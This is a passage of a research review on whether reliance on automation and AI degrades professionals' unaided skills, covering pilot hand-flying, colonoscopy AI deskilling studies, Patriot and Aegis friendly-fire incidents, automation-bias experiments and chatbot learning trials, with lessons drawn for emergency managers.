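The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, was worried about automation long before flight 447. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, an earlier FAA team was concerned about accidents such as the crash of a China Airlines A300. The first officer, flying an approach by hand, accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing. The crew then engaged the autopilot and did not notice that it was adjusting the tail to raise the nose. It is not clear that more hand-flying would have prevented the crash, since the crew had trouble understanding what the automation was doing.

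In January 2013 the FAA advised airlines to encourage hand-flying when conditions allowed. Later that year it issued a rule requiring simulator training in full stalls and in hand-flying without reliable airspeed readings, two of the gaps that flight 447 had exposed. Its broader 2022 guidance on flightpath management treats hand-flying, monitoring and the use of automation as parts of one job. Captain David McKenney, who co-chaired a working group on flight deck automation that reported to the FAA, wrote in *Maintaining basic skills while managing change* that skills pilots once thought of as typical are now "basic or reversionary".

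The broader approach fits the evidence better, because hand-flying in ordinary service gives pilots practice mainly in controlling the aircraft, and much less in the navigation and diagnosis that Casner's pilots struggled with most. Casner and colleagues recommended practising those skills directly, possibly on computer-based simulators, and following the automation's work more actively. They were unsure whether people could get much better at monitoring a system that seldom fails.

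Practising in service also has risks. Ebbatson describes an Airbus A321 crew who chose to hand-fly an approach to East Midlands airport in fairly good weather. They had not set the flight director correctly and ended up slightly too high. They then switched it off, let the speed fall too far and struck the runway with the tail, badly damaging the aircraft. A duty officer who planned a real evacuation without her tool, just to stay in practice, would similarly risk other people's safety, which is a reason to practise in exercises instead.

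It is hard to say whether the FAA's measures have worked. Ebbatson's data predate the 2013 advice, and Haslbeck and Hoermann collected theirs in 2011 and 2013, so neither study can show an effect. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that the FAA was not well placed to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand. Without that figure, it is difficult to tell whether pilots followed the advice, let alone whether it improved their skills.

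### How far the comparison goes

Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues could tell that nine of their 57 pilots were outside the limits because pilots hold licences they can lose, sit regular simulator checks and fly much the same approach every time. Most emergency managers take no comparable test, and each flood needs a different plan, so an operations centre could have a similar proportion of weak performers without anyone knowing.

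Pilots also start from a higher skill level. Casner and colleagues warned that their findings on hand-flying depend on pilots having mastered it first. A part-time duty officer who has worked two floods may never have mastered planning, and her skills may fade sooner.

Other differences make her position easier. She normally has minutes or hours to decide rather than seconds, and can ring the forecaster if a figure looks odd. Her tool recommends a plan for her to approve, so if she reads the plan properly, she may use more of her own judgement each day than a pilot whose autopilot is flying.

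Recent practice protected pilots' skills better than long experience did, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to crisis management. It appeared in two separate groups of pilots and agrees with the general research on skill decay. But both groups were flying by hand, and the size of the effect in an operations centre is unknown. Until someone measures it, a manager planning a rota would be unwise to assume that the longest-serving officer will cope best without the tool.

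## Has AI made doctors worse at working without it?

The automation in those cockpits was not AI. The most direct evidence of how well professionals work without an AI tool they have got used to comes from colonoscopy. One Polish study found that experienced doctors did worse, while later studies in Norway and Japan found no decline.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI draws a box on the live video around anything that looks like a growth. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is their adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to get bowel cancer afterwards.

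### The Polish study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined records from four Polish centres that installed an AI tool in late 2021 as part of a trial. The AI then came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the AI arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the AI arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it. All 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

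Before the doctors began using AI, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when working without it, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The drop was 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If using AI caused the drop, then in about one patient in 17 the doctors missed adenomas they would previously have found. Detection fell at all four centres, and only four doctors improved.

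Budzyń and colleagues think people start to rely too much on such a tool and become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they must decide without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when the AI was on, and another in which doctors checking mammograms detected less when they expected computer support. But nobody tracked the Polish doctors' eyes or measured their motivation, so this explanation is a reasonable guess.

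### Testing the objections

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) brings together the main published objections. One is that the patients were different. Those examined after the AI arrived were slightly younger (a median of 59, against 62) and more of them were men (45%, against 38%). Budzyń and colleagues point out that men have more adenomas, so the larger share of men should have raised the detection rate. The younger age should have lowered it, and age matters more. The doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and 15% of younger ones. But after the researchers adjusted for both age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before, almost the same as without the adjustment, so age and sex don't explain the drop.

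Differences that the researchers could not measure might explain the fall in adenoma detection. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the study, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. Those people may have had fewer adenomas. The records did not include the reason for the colonoscopy in 37% of cases, so this is hard to check.

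Doctors may also have been more rushed. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, and Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that fatigue or lack of time could have lowered detection. But these figures cover only diagnostic colonoscopies, and the national programme's screening colonoscopies had stopped, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less. The researchers could not rule out rushing because they had no data on withdrawal time, which is how long a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out.

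The study's secondary results did not fall significantly, but this is only weak evidence against a real loss of skill, though Margondai and colleagues also find the two hard to reconcile. The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, which is in line with the main result but could have arisen by chance. The average for advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, stayed at about 0.06, but there were so few that the doctors could have been missing nearly half of those they used to find without the study detecting it. Still, if the doctors did get worse, the evidence suggests they missed more small growths rather than more of the most dangerous ones.

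The last of these objections is that it would be odd for doctors to depend on this kind of AI when an earlier trial found no benefit from it, but people can depend on a tool that does not help them. In *Computer-aided Detection of Polyps Does Not Improve Colonoscopist Performance*, Ladabaum, Shepard and colleagues (2023) put the tool in one Stanford unit for three months and used five other units for comparison. The trial was not randomised, although Margondai and colleagues say it was. The 24 doctors found adenomas in 40.1% of colonoscopies with the tool, against 41.8% before. Ladabaum and colleagues worried that the AI gave doctors "a false sense of comfort", so that they unconsciously inspected the bowel less thoroughly.

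A much larger study has since found a benefit in routine practice. Researchers randomly chose which American veterans' hospitals got the tool first and analysed more than 334,000 colonoscopies, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 sites with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the 97 without. The study did not test how doctors at the AI sites performed when the tool was off.

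Budzyń and colleagues also suspected that earlier randomised trials had exaggerated the benefit of AI, because doctors in those trials also treated the comparison patients and may have done worse than usual without the tool. In the veterans' study, the comparison sites had no AI, so exposure to it could not have affected their doctors. The sites with AI still gained about five points relative to them, compared with an average gain of about eight in twenty earlier trials. The earlier trials may therefore have exaggerated the benefit somewhat, but the veterans' study also involved different hospitals and patients, which could explain the difference.

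The Polish study has a weakness that bothers me-too critics less than it should: it had no comparison centres.

On days when the AI was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% they found before it was introduced. Because the AI normally raises detection, the rate should have been higher than before. Something therefore seems to have lowered detection both with and without the AI. The doctors may have searched less carefully, but the new patients or the busier schedule could equally explain the drop. Comparison with centres that didn't use AI over the same months would have helped to separate these causes.

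The journal later printed several letters about the study and a reply from three of its researchers, who called their work hypothesis-generating and said the field needed high-quality trials to find out whether the effect was real.

### What later studies found

The main contrary result came in June 2026 from *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). The study followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The table gives the percentage of colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma, for the Polish study, or a growth of at least 5 millimetres, for the Norwegian one.

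| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4 | 25.3 | 22.4 |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error on the change in the odds of finding a growth runs from a 24% drop to a 12% rise. A drop as large as the Polish estimate of 31% is therefore unlikely, but a smaller one is possible.

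The result for the less experienced doctors is harder to interpret. They were still learning, and their last phase came well over a year after their first, so ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. If the Polish doctors were mainly missing very small growths, the Norwegian study would not have detected the same problem in either group because of its 5-millimetre threshold.

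Pedersen and colleagues offer another explanation for the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The effect may therefore wear off once doctors stop using AI.

A Japanese study makes that explanation less convincing. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a centre that put AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms, so its doctors also worked both with and without it. Over three years and 4,712 colonoscopies, unaided detection did not fall, and doctors who had started with high detection rates improved. However, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the same journal, cautions that the study covered a single centre and that its team included developers of the AI. Doctors could also have improved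 over three years for unrelated reasons.

There is even less evidence on never-skilling. Jason Dominitz, who led the veterans' study, asked whether AI would train new doctors "to look for green boxes rather than to look for polyps". In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported better quality measures in the later colonoscopies of doctors who had trained with AI, but the study included only six doctors.

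*Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, found direct evidence of clinical deskilling in only the Polish study. That study is a reason to look for the effect elsewhere, but on its own it does not establish that AI makes doctors worse at working without it.

### Lost skill or lost attention?

Even if AI caused the Polish drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubted that people with 27 years of experience could lose skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead. The research on skill decay supports him, because it concerns people who had little or no practice, whereas the Polish doctors were still doing almost half of their colonoscopies without AI.

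Less careful searching fits the timing better than lost skill does. A doctor used to seeing a box around each growth may wait for one even when the tool is off. The cause matters for the remedy, because a reminder or a few days without the tool might restore attention, while a lost skill needs retraining.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in one of the letters about the Polish study, suggest a more benign possibility, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors who can count on AI to spot growths may put more effort into exposing every part of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. Van de Sande and colleagues think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. They recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI and scheduling regular practice with it off. The Polish records can't show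 whether the doctors redirected their effort this way.

### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias is a different problem, because it arises while the tool is on. In the Polish study, the doctors had no advice to follow on the days in question, though one expert quoted by Science Media Centre described the result as automation bias.

Experiments can test automation bias directly by giving people deliberately wrong advice. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked radiologists of varying experience to rate mammograms after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI. When that rating was wrong, radiologists at every level did much worse, although the most experienced were misled least. Ziadeh and Knoche also found in their survey that expertise gave only partial protection.

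*AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 experiment by Teng and colleagues in which medical students saw misleading explanations from an AI. Their diagnoses were less accurate than with no explanation, and their confidence no longer indicated whether they were right. A flood tool that gives a fluent but mistaken reason for its forecast might similarly mislead a duty officer.

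These experiments compare how people perform over a short period with bad advice and with either good advice or none. They don't test whether anyone has become less able to do the work alone. The radiologists who accepted a wrong rating might have rated the same mammogram correctly before seeing it.

A tool may also distract people from things that matter more. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that the Japanese doctors had found 31 invasive cancers without AI but only 16 with it, in groups of equal size. They suggested that the AI had distracted doctors with trivial growths. Okumura, in *Reply to Henry and East*, answered that the numbers were small and that the cancers averaged about two centimetres across, so doctors would hardly need help to see them. He thought unmeasured differences between the patients were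 a more likely cause. That seems reasonable, but a tool could still raise the number of things people find without improving the result that matters.

### Clinicians' fears

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports on a survey of American health workers, published in June 2026, in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses were worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. The figures measure only worry, since nobody tested the respondents' skills. A doctor could be worried because she has noticed herself getting worse, seen it in a colleague or read about the Polish study.

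Like some of the pilots, a doctor who is losing a skill may not notice, and one who is worried may be practising more than her colleagues. In the veterans' study, only a quarter of the 124 doctors surveyed were worried about over-reliance on the colonoscopy tool. The two surveys are not directly comparable, because these doctors were asked about one tool that most of them used regularly, but the gap suggests that worry depends a good deal on which doctors are asked and what they are asked about.

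The survey suggests that many clinicians might welcome practice without AI, so an emergency service that wants its staff to work some shifts without it could meet less resistance than it expects.

### From the clinic to the control room

Call-takers and triage staff handle enough cases for a study like the Polish one, and their decisions can often be checked later, for example by comparing the priority a call received with what the ambulance crew found. A dispatch centre could therefore copy the useful part of the Polish design by switching an AI tool off on randomly chosen days. It should also measure performance before introducing the tool and, if possible, compare its results with those of a centre without one. Researchers have already run a randomised trial of an AI tool in Copenhagen's dispatch centre, so such experiments are feasible, though a centre would need to keep callers safe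 on the days without the tool.

In colonoscopy, the AI can only mark growths that the doctor has brought into view, and two of the doctors who wrote to the journal pointed out that current tools do not warn when part of the bowel has gone unexamined. Similarly, software that monitors emergency calls can flag a worrying phrase but can't flag an answer to a question that nobody asked. If a call-taker starts waiting for the software's prompts and asks fewer questions, the software will have less information to analyse and both may miss the danger.

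Very little of this applies to duty officers and planners. The Polish researchers needed 1,443 colonoscopies to detect a drop of six percentage points, but an operations centre may handle only a dozen incidents a year, no two alike. A pathologist can confirm that a growth is an adenoma, but there is no equivalent test of whether a planner sent boats to the right streets.

The results from Norway are also less reassuring for disaster planning than for dispatch. After the clinics took the AI away, each doctor went back to regular unaided work, and the researchers averaged the results, usually over dozens of colonoscopies. If the doctors were rusty for the first few, the average would barely change. A duty officer whose planning tool fails during a flood may not have written a plan by hand for two years, and the town depends on her first attempt.

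## What do military decision aids show about training and over-reliance?

An air-defence crew can wait weeks before it has to make a decision, and then have only seconds to make it. Its job is more like a duty officer's than a doctor's, since most doctors see patients every working day. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft that the system had mistaken for missiles. The general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre wanted to know how anyone could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

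He asked the Army Research Laboratory to investigate. John Hawley, a psychologist there who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, led the project. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) concluded that the crews had largely done what the Army had trained them to do.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot's radar tracks objects in the air, and its software classifies each one as an aircraft or some kind of missile. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

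On 23 March 2003, the Patriot software classified a British Tornado as a radar-homing missile. The crew had less than ten seconds to decide, and the shot killed both airmen. To add a human check before any launch, commanders then kept the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode, as Hawley (2017) recounts in *Patriot Wars*. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to be made ready, intending only to prepare them, but the first one available fired automatically. It destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. The extra check failed because the officer either did not know that the launchers would fire automatically or forgot under pressure.

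The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine enemy missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and at least eight of those engagements succeeded. But two of the 11 engagements by American crews were against friendly aircraft. Allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile, so even a very rare error was likely to kill someone eventually.

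The panel identified three main weaknesses. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft worked very poorly, and the batteries received too little information from other radars and aircraft. Patriot ran largely automatically, and its operators were trained to trust its software, an approach better suited to a heavy missile attack than to airspace with many friendly aircraft. Over-reliance is therefore only part of the explanation, and the panel cautioned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

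### How operators became monitors

When Patriot entered service in the 1980s, the Army told crews not to use automatic mode because the software handled ambiguous situations badly. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews needed that mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which arrived too fast for people to control each step. After the war, the Army was very confident in the system. According to Hawley, it then reduced its crews' training and experience levels.

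Hawley argues that automating Patriot increased the need for training, because someone who supervises software has to understand it well enough to know when it is wrong. Patriot's designers had assumed that automation would reduce that need. As the Army added automation, operators gradually became monitors, but their training still consisted mainly of set procedures. An Army board of inquiry criticised this training for emphasising "rote drills" over judgement. Crews who were good at the drills believed they were ready for combat. Earlier tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but their training did not cover this.

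Under these conditions, human approval may add little protection. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that in some of the 2003 incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the mistaken engagement. A town that requires its duty officer to approve every AI-drafted evacuation plan could have the same problem if the officer has never learned how such plans go wrong.

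Little of this is evidence of deskilling. The clearest claim of lost skill comes from an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The briefing concluded that some of the skills officers needed to keep track of the aircraft around them had "atrophied" because of 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles. It also recommended running the systems manually, but it did not attribute the lost skills to automation. Officers who joined during those years may never have had the skills. None of these investigations compared the same operators' unaided performance before and after years of using the system.

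The case for over-reliance is stronger, but the Army was its main source. Army culture encouraged crews to trust the system without question, and its 2002 guidance made automatic mode the default. An operator who obeys such guidance is following orders rather than making an individual error of judgement, so warning him about automation bias would do little unless those orders changed.

Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in a 1992 paper, so he had some stake in being proved right, but the Defense Science Board's separate review supports his main points. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) puts more weight on how armed forces buy and develop software, and uses the Patriot shootdowns as one of four cases. Another is the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John McCain and an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations pointed to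 problems with the ship's navigation software. Both explanations can be true, since poor software demands more of a crew and poor training leaves the crew less able to cope. But an agency that accepts only Hawley's point about training might keep retraining people to work around a tool it should replace.

### What changed after 2003

In 2004 Hawley's team mainly recommended that the Army redesign the operators' role so that soldiers made the firing decisions, and that it develop much more expert crews. Hawley later wrote that crews need hands-on practice with "tough cases" and must learn from experience when to trust the system. The Defense Science Board also wanted training to include surprises. Pilots' simulator training before the Air France crash had lacked them too.

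The U.S. Army stated in 2004 that it had improved Patriot's hardware, software and procedures. But when it prepared a unit to test new software in 2005 and 2006, Hawley found that crews were completing their training sessions without reaching the required standard. During the test, friendly shootdowns like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent". The testers also treated the operators' performance as secondary and wanted to measure it mostly with questionnaires. Hawley objected that people who are new to a system often don't know what they are missing. An emergency agency would learn just as little about its staff's skill by asking whether they like a planning tool, or by judging training by attendance.

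By 2017 the Army was teaching operators to question the software's classifications and had increased oversight of firing decisions. But courses were not much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Similar errors still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script. Hawley also doubted that simulators could fully solve the problem, because the extreme situations in which people most need to intervene are the hardest to simulate.

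He did not want the Army to abandon automation. A large missile attack could overwhelm people who made every decision themselves, and a crew that trusted the system too little could also fail.

### The Navy's approach

The US Navy's Aegis system defends warships much as Patriot defends territory, and it can also fire without human input. Kahn and colleagues compare how the two services use them. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify an aircraft, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 training manual told crews that the electronic identification equipment might well be faulty and that they should send aircraft to investigate. If time was short, however, they had to assume that a contact was hostile when it did not give the correct reply, so a crew that distrusted its equipment could still shoot down the wrong aircraft.

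The comparison shows that organisations can use similar technology in quite different ways, but not that the Navy's way is safer. Patriot crews and warship crews work in different conditions, and the study does not compare their error rates.

The Navy's approach also needs more people. After 2003 the Army tried adding a coordination centre to Patriot battalions, similar to the room from which an Aegis ship directs a battle. According to Hawley, this was an implicit admission that two people in a van could no longer do the job. An emergency manager who works alone has no colleague to check an important recommendation, and might have to arrange for a neighbouring authority or the regional forecaster to do it.

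### Did the Vincennes crew reject the computer?

In 1988, during the Iran–Iraq War, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. The ship's Aegis system correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite the Vincennes disaster as a case of algorithm aversion, in which the crew "rejected" the system's correct output. But the 2024 study they cite makes the weaker claim that the crew "did not seem to recognize the information". People who reject a tool's output have understood it and decided not to believe it, whereas people under extreme stress may misread a display they trust completely. If the crew misread the display, more confidence in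 Aegis would not have saved the airliner, though a clearer display might have. Ding's study also includes the Vincennes among its cases of flawed software development.

The weaker claim is safer, and it still makes the Vincennes a good example of a failed human check, though a poor example of algorithm aversion. A duty officer could make the same kind of error by reading a forecast for the wrong bridge, and changing how much she trusts the tool would not help her.

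### Testing the public and future officers

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal publication 2024) reports an experiment that measured such errors more directly, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

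The chance that people changed their answer after advice from an AI was 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI, while people who know more understand its limits. That may be true, but changing an answer doesn't necessarily show bias, because some of the advice was right. Many participants also had good reason to want help, since the average score in practice rounds without time pressure was 2.65 out of five, barely better than guessing.

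In 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. The table shows the main results for AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves.

| Result | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
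| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all trials with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong advice when the advice was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as rejecting right advice, as a share of all trials with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, since the adjusted figures don't overlap even with their margins of error, which run from 15.0% to 21.3% for the public and from 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets. Kahn and colleagues describe the cadets as better calibrated and suggest that their military and AI training may be the reason.

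The cause of this difference is less clear. The adjusted estimate accounted for people's background in AI and their accuracy in practice, but neither predicted who would follow wrong advice, so something else about the cadets must explain much of the gap. It could be their military training, or the kind of person who gets into West Point or volunteers for a survey. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed it, in return for a tiny amount of course credit. The public also took the survey three years before the cadets did, when people had less experience of AI.

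"Better calibrated" should also mean accepting good advice, and on that measure the two groups look the same. The measure is doubtful, however, because the study counts 229 rejections of right advice, while the advice was right in only about half of the cadets' 516 trials, or roughly 258. Given how accurate the cadets were in practice, they had probably already chosen the right answer in many of those trials and kept it. The figures therefore can't show how often either group rejected help it needed.

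The survey took the cadets about 12 minutes, and nobody's safety depended on their answers. It tested whether people acted on wrong advice, but not whether they missed something the AI had failed to flag or how their skills changed with use. A new duty officer who rejects a bad forecast in her first week may respond differently after six years with a tool that is nearly always right.

### Planning staffs

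A military headquarters is a closer parallel to an emergency operations centre than a missile crew is, because its staff combine reports, allocate resources and draft plans. Kahn and colleagues list AI tools that propose courses of action, plan supplies and prioritise medical care. Most military decision-support tools were still in development when they wrote, but armed forces had begun using some.

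One of their examples shows how an organisation could become dependent on AI even if none of its staff lost a skill. With an AI system called Maven, a US Army corps needed 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had required more than 2,000 support staff in the 2003 Iraq war. If the software failed, those 20 could not do the work of 2,000 by hand, however skilled they were. The river town would face the same problem on a smaller scale if it bought software and then cut its night shift.

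Hawley cites Army evaluators who found in 2006 that units did not appear to have the time, resources or people to train adequately on digital command systems. According to a study he also cites, of a digitally networked brigade, such systems could hinder soldiers who were not proficient with them. Chatbots are easier to operate than these systems were, so a busy office may be tempted to skip training altogether, even though a chatbot's fluent plan can be hard to check.

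Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that simply putting a person in charge of a tool creates a false sense of security. Sometimes the person should stay out of the way. The US Navy, for example, tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the computer handles the launch more reliably. Kahn thinks armed forces are well placed to decide when people should rely on a tool, since they can test it, write rules for its use and require training. Emergency agencies can do some of this, but a small town cannot order its volunteers, charities and neighbouring authorities to train together.

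## Do people who work with language models perform worse without them?

Crisis managers probably use chatbots more than any other kind of AI, judging by the workshops that Greenberg and Anderson describe. They seem to use them mostly for drafting and summarising, though no survey ranks the uses. HSToday's *The AI for Disasters + Emergencies (AIDE) Report* describes emergency managers who summarise situation reports and draft plans with AI. In a fire-service survey covered by FireRescue1, 24 of 156 respondents used AI for work such as after-action reports, and only five used it for incident command and strategy.

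A chatbot can do most of a planner's desk work, including much of the thinking, whereas a colonoscopy tool does one narrow task. Researchers have begun to test how well people work after losing access to a chatbot, but they have tested students, programmers, customer-service staff and paid online volunteers, not emergency managers.

### Ten minutes with a chatbot

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online, of whom 1,058 were included in the analysis. In the first, everyone worked through 12 fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3. Some had a chatbot that already held the solution, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. The session took about 13 minutes. The second experiment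 repeated the first with better controls, and the third used reading comprehension questions.

The table shows how people did on the last three problems, when nobody had help.

| Experiment | Solved: had chatbot earlier | Solved: never had it | Skipped: had chatbot earlier | Skipped: never had it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
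| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but a weak participant with the chatbot could pass that test by copying its answers. They removed 43 people from the comparison group and only six chatbot users. In the second experiment, they screened everyone with an unaided test beforehand, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping also became small enough to be due to chance.

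Even the smaller gap may not reflect a lost skill. The comparison group had just practised on 11 problems by themselves, while many chatbot users had practised on few or none. Low motivation may also have contributed, since people were paid the same whether or not they answered correctly. Liu and colleagues suggest that working alone feels slower and harder after a chatbot has solved problems in seconds. A duty officer has a much stronger reason to keep going during a flood, but on a quiet afternoon she might be less willing to read forty field reports herself if she is used to getting a summary.

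In the second experiment, 61% of the chatbot group said they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the comparison group. The people who asked for hints could have been more able or more motivated to begin with, so their result doesn't show that asking for hints is safe. Those who had the chatbot and chose not to use it solved 89%, well above the comparison group, although neither group had used AI. They must have been more able or more motivated in some way that the easy screening test missed.

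### Learning something new

Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports a trial that comes closer to professional work. In it, 52 software engineers, most of them junior, learned to use an unfamiliar library (a package of ready-made code). Some had an AI assistant that could write the code for them. In a quiz shortly afterwards, those with the assistant scored 50% on average and those without it scored 67%. Those with the assistant finished the task about two minutes faster, a difference that could be due to chance.

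The gap was widest on questions about finding and explaining errors in code. Engineers without the assistant had made more errors during the task, and Anthropic suspects that they learned by fixing them. The debugging result is the most relevant to planners, because someone who has a model draft a plan needs above all to notice what is wrong with it. Anthropic sells AI coding tools, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

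*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), which reports the trial, distinguishes six ways of using the assistant. Twelve engineers relied on it to write or repair their code, and their groups averaged less than 40% on the quiz. Another 12 asked it to explain things, and their groups averaged at least 65%, about the same as the engineers who had no assistant. The groups were very small, and the engineers chose how to use the assistant, so the trial can't show that asking for explanations protected anyone's learning.

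A school trial in Turkey tested this more directly by randomly assigning different kinds of help. Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classrooms. They had four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with textbooks and notes. A second also had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and a third had the same model set up to give teacher-designed hints instead of solutions.

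The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but in a later exam without it, its users scored 17% lower than pupils who had never had AI. The guided tutor raised practice scores by 127%, and its users did about as well in the exam as pupils without AI. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, cautions that this suggests but does not establish that better design can prevent the harm.

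The guided tutor also brought no clear benefit in the exam, even though practice scores had more than doubled. A supervisor who looked only at the practice work would have thought the tutor's users were learning far more than everyone else. Similarly, a new planner who drafts excellent plans with a chatbot may be learning a great deal about planning or almost nothing.

### Students who learned more with AI

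Some people learn more with a chatbot. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as carbon capture, and write an essay about it. They let a randomly chosen group use AI. On a test right afterwards, taken without AI, that group scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later it was still 3.9 points ahead, and its members also wrote better essays without AI.

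The way the students used AI probably explains much of the difference from Liu's results. About 61% of those who used it worked alongside it, mainly by asking it to explain ideas, and only 9% had it do the writing. Those who had it do the writing handed in better essays on the day, but their advantage had disappeared a week later. The students also knew their payment depended on how well they did, which gave them a reason to learn.

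How much people learn may also depend on how they use the time AI saves. Everyone in this experiment had the same 35 minutes, and students with AI spent slightly less of it writing and slightly more reading and searching. An emergency manager who saves three hours on a plan may have to use them for her next task. If she instead phones the neighbouring fire service to check the plan's assumptions, she may learn more than she would have by writing the whole plan herself.

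AI can also coach people while they do the work. Fan describes a trial in which 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by nearly one standard deviation on most measures. Call-takers could practise calming frightened callers in a similar way, but the trial tested general communication skills, so it doesn't establish how well this coaching would work for emergency calls.

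### Support agents during outages

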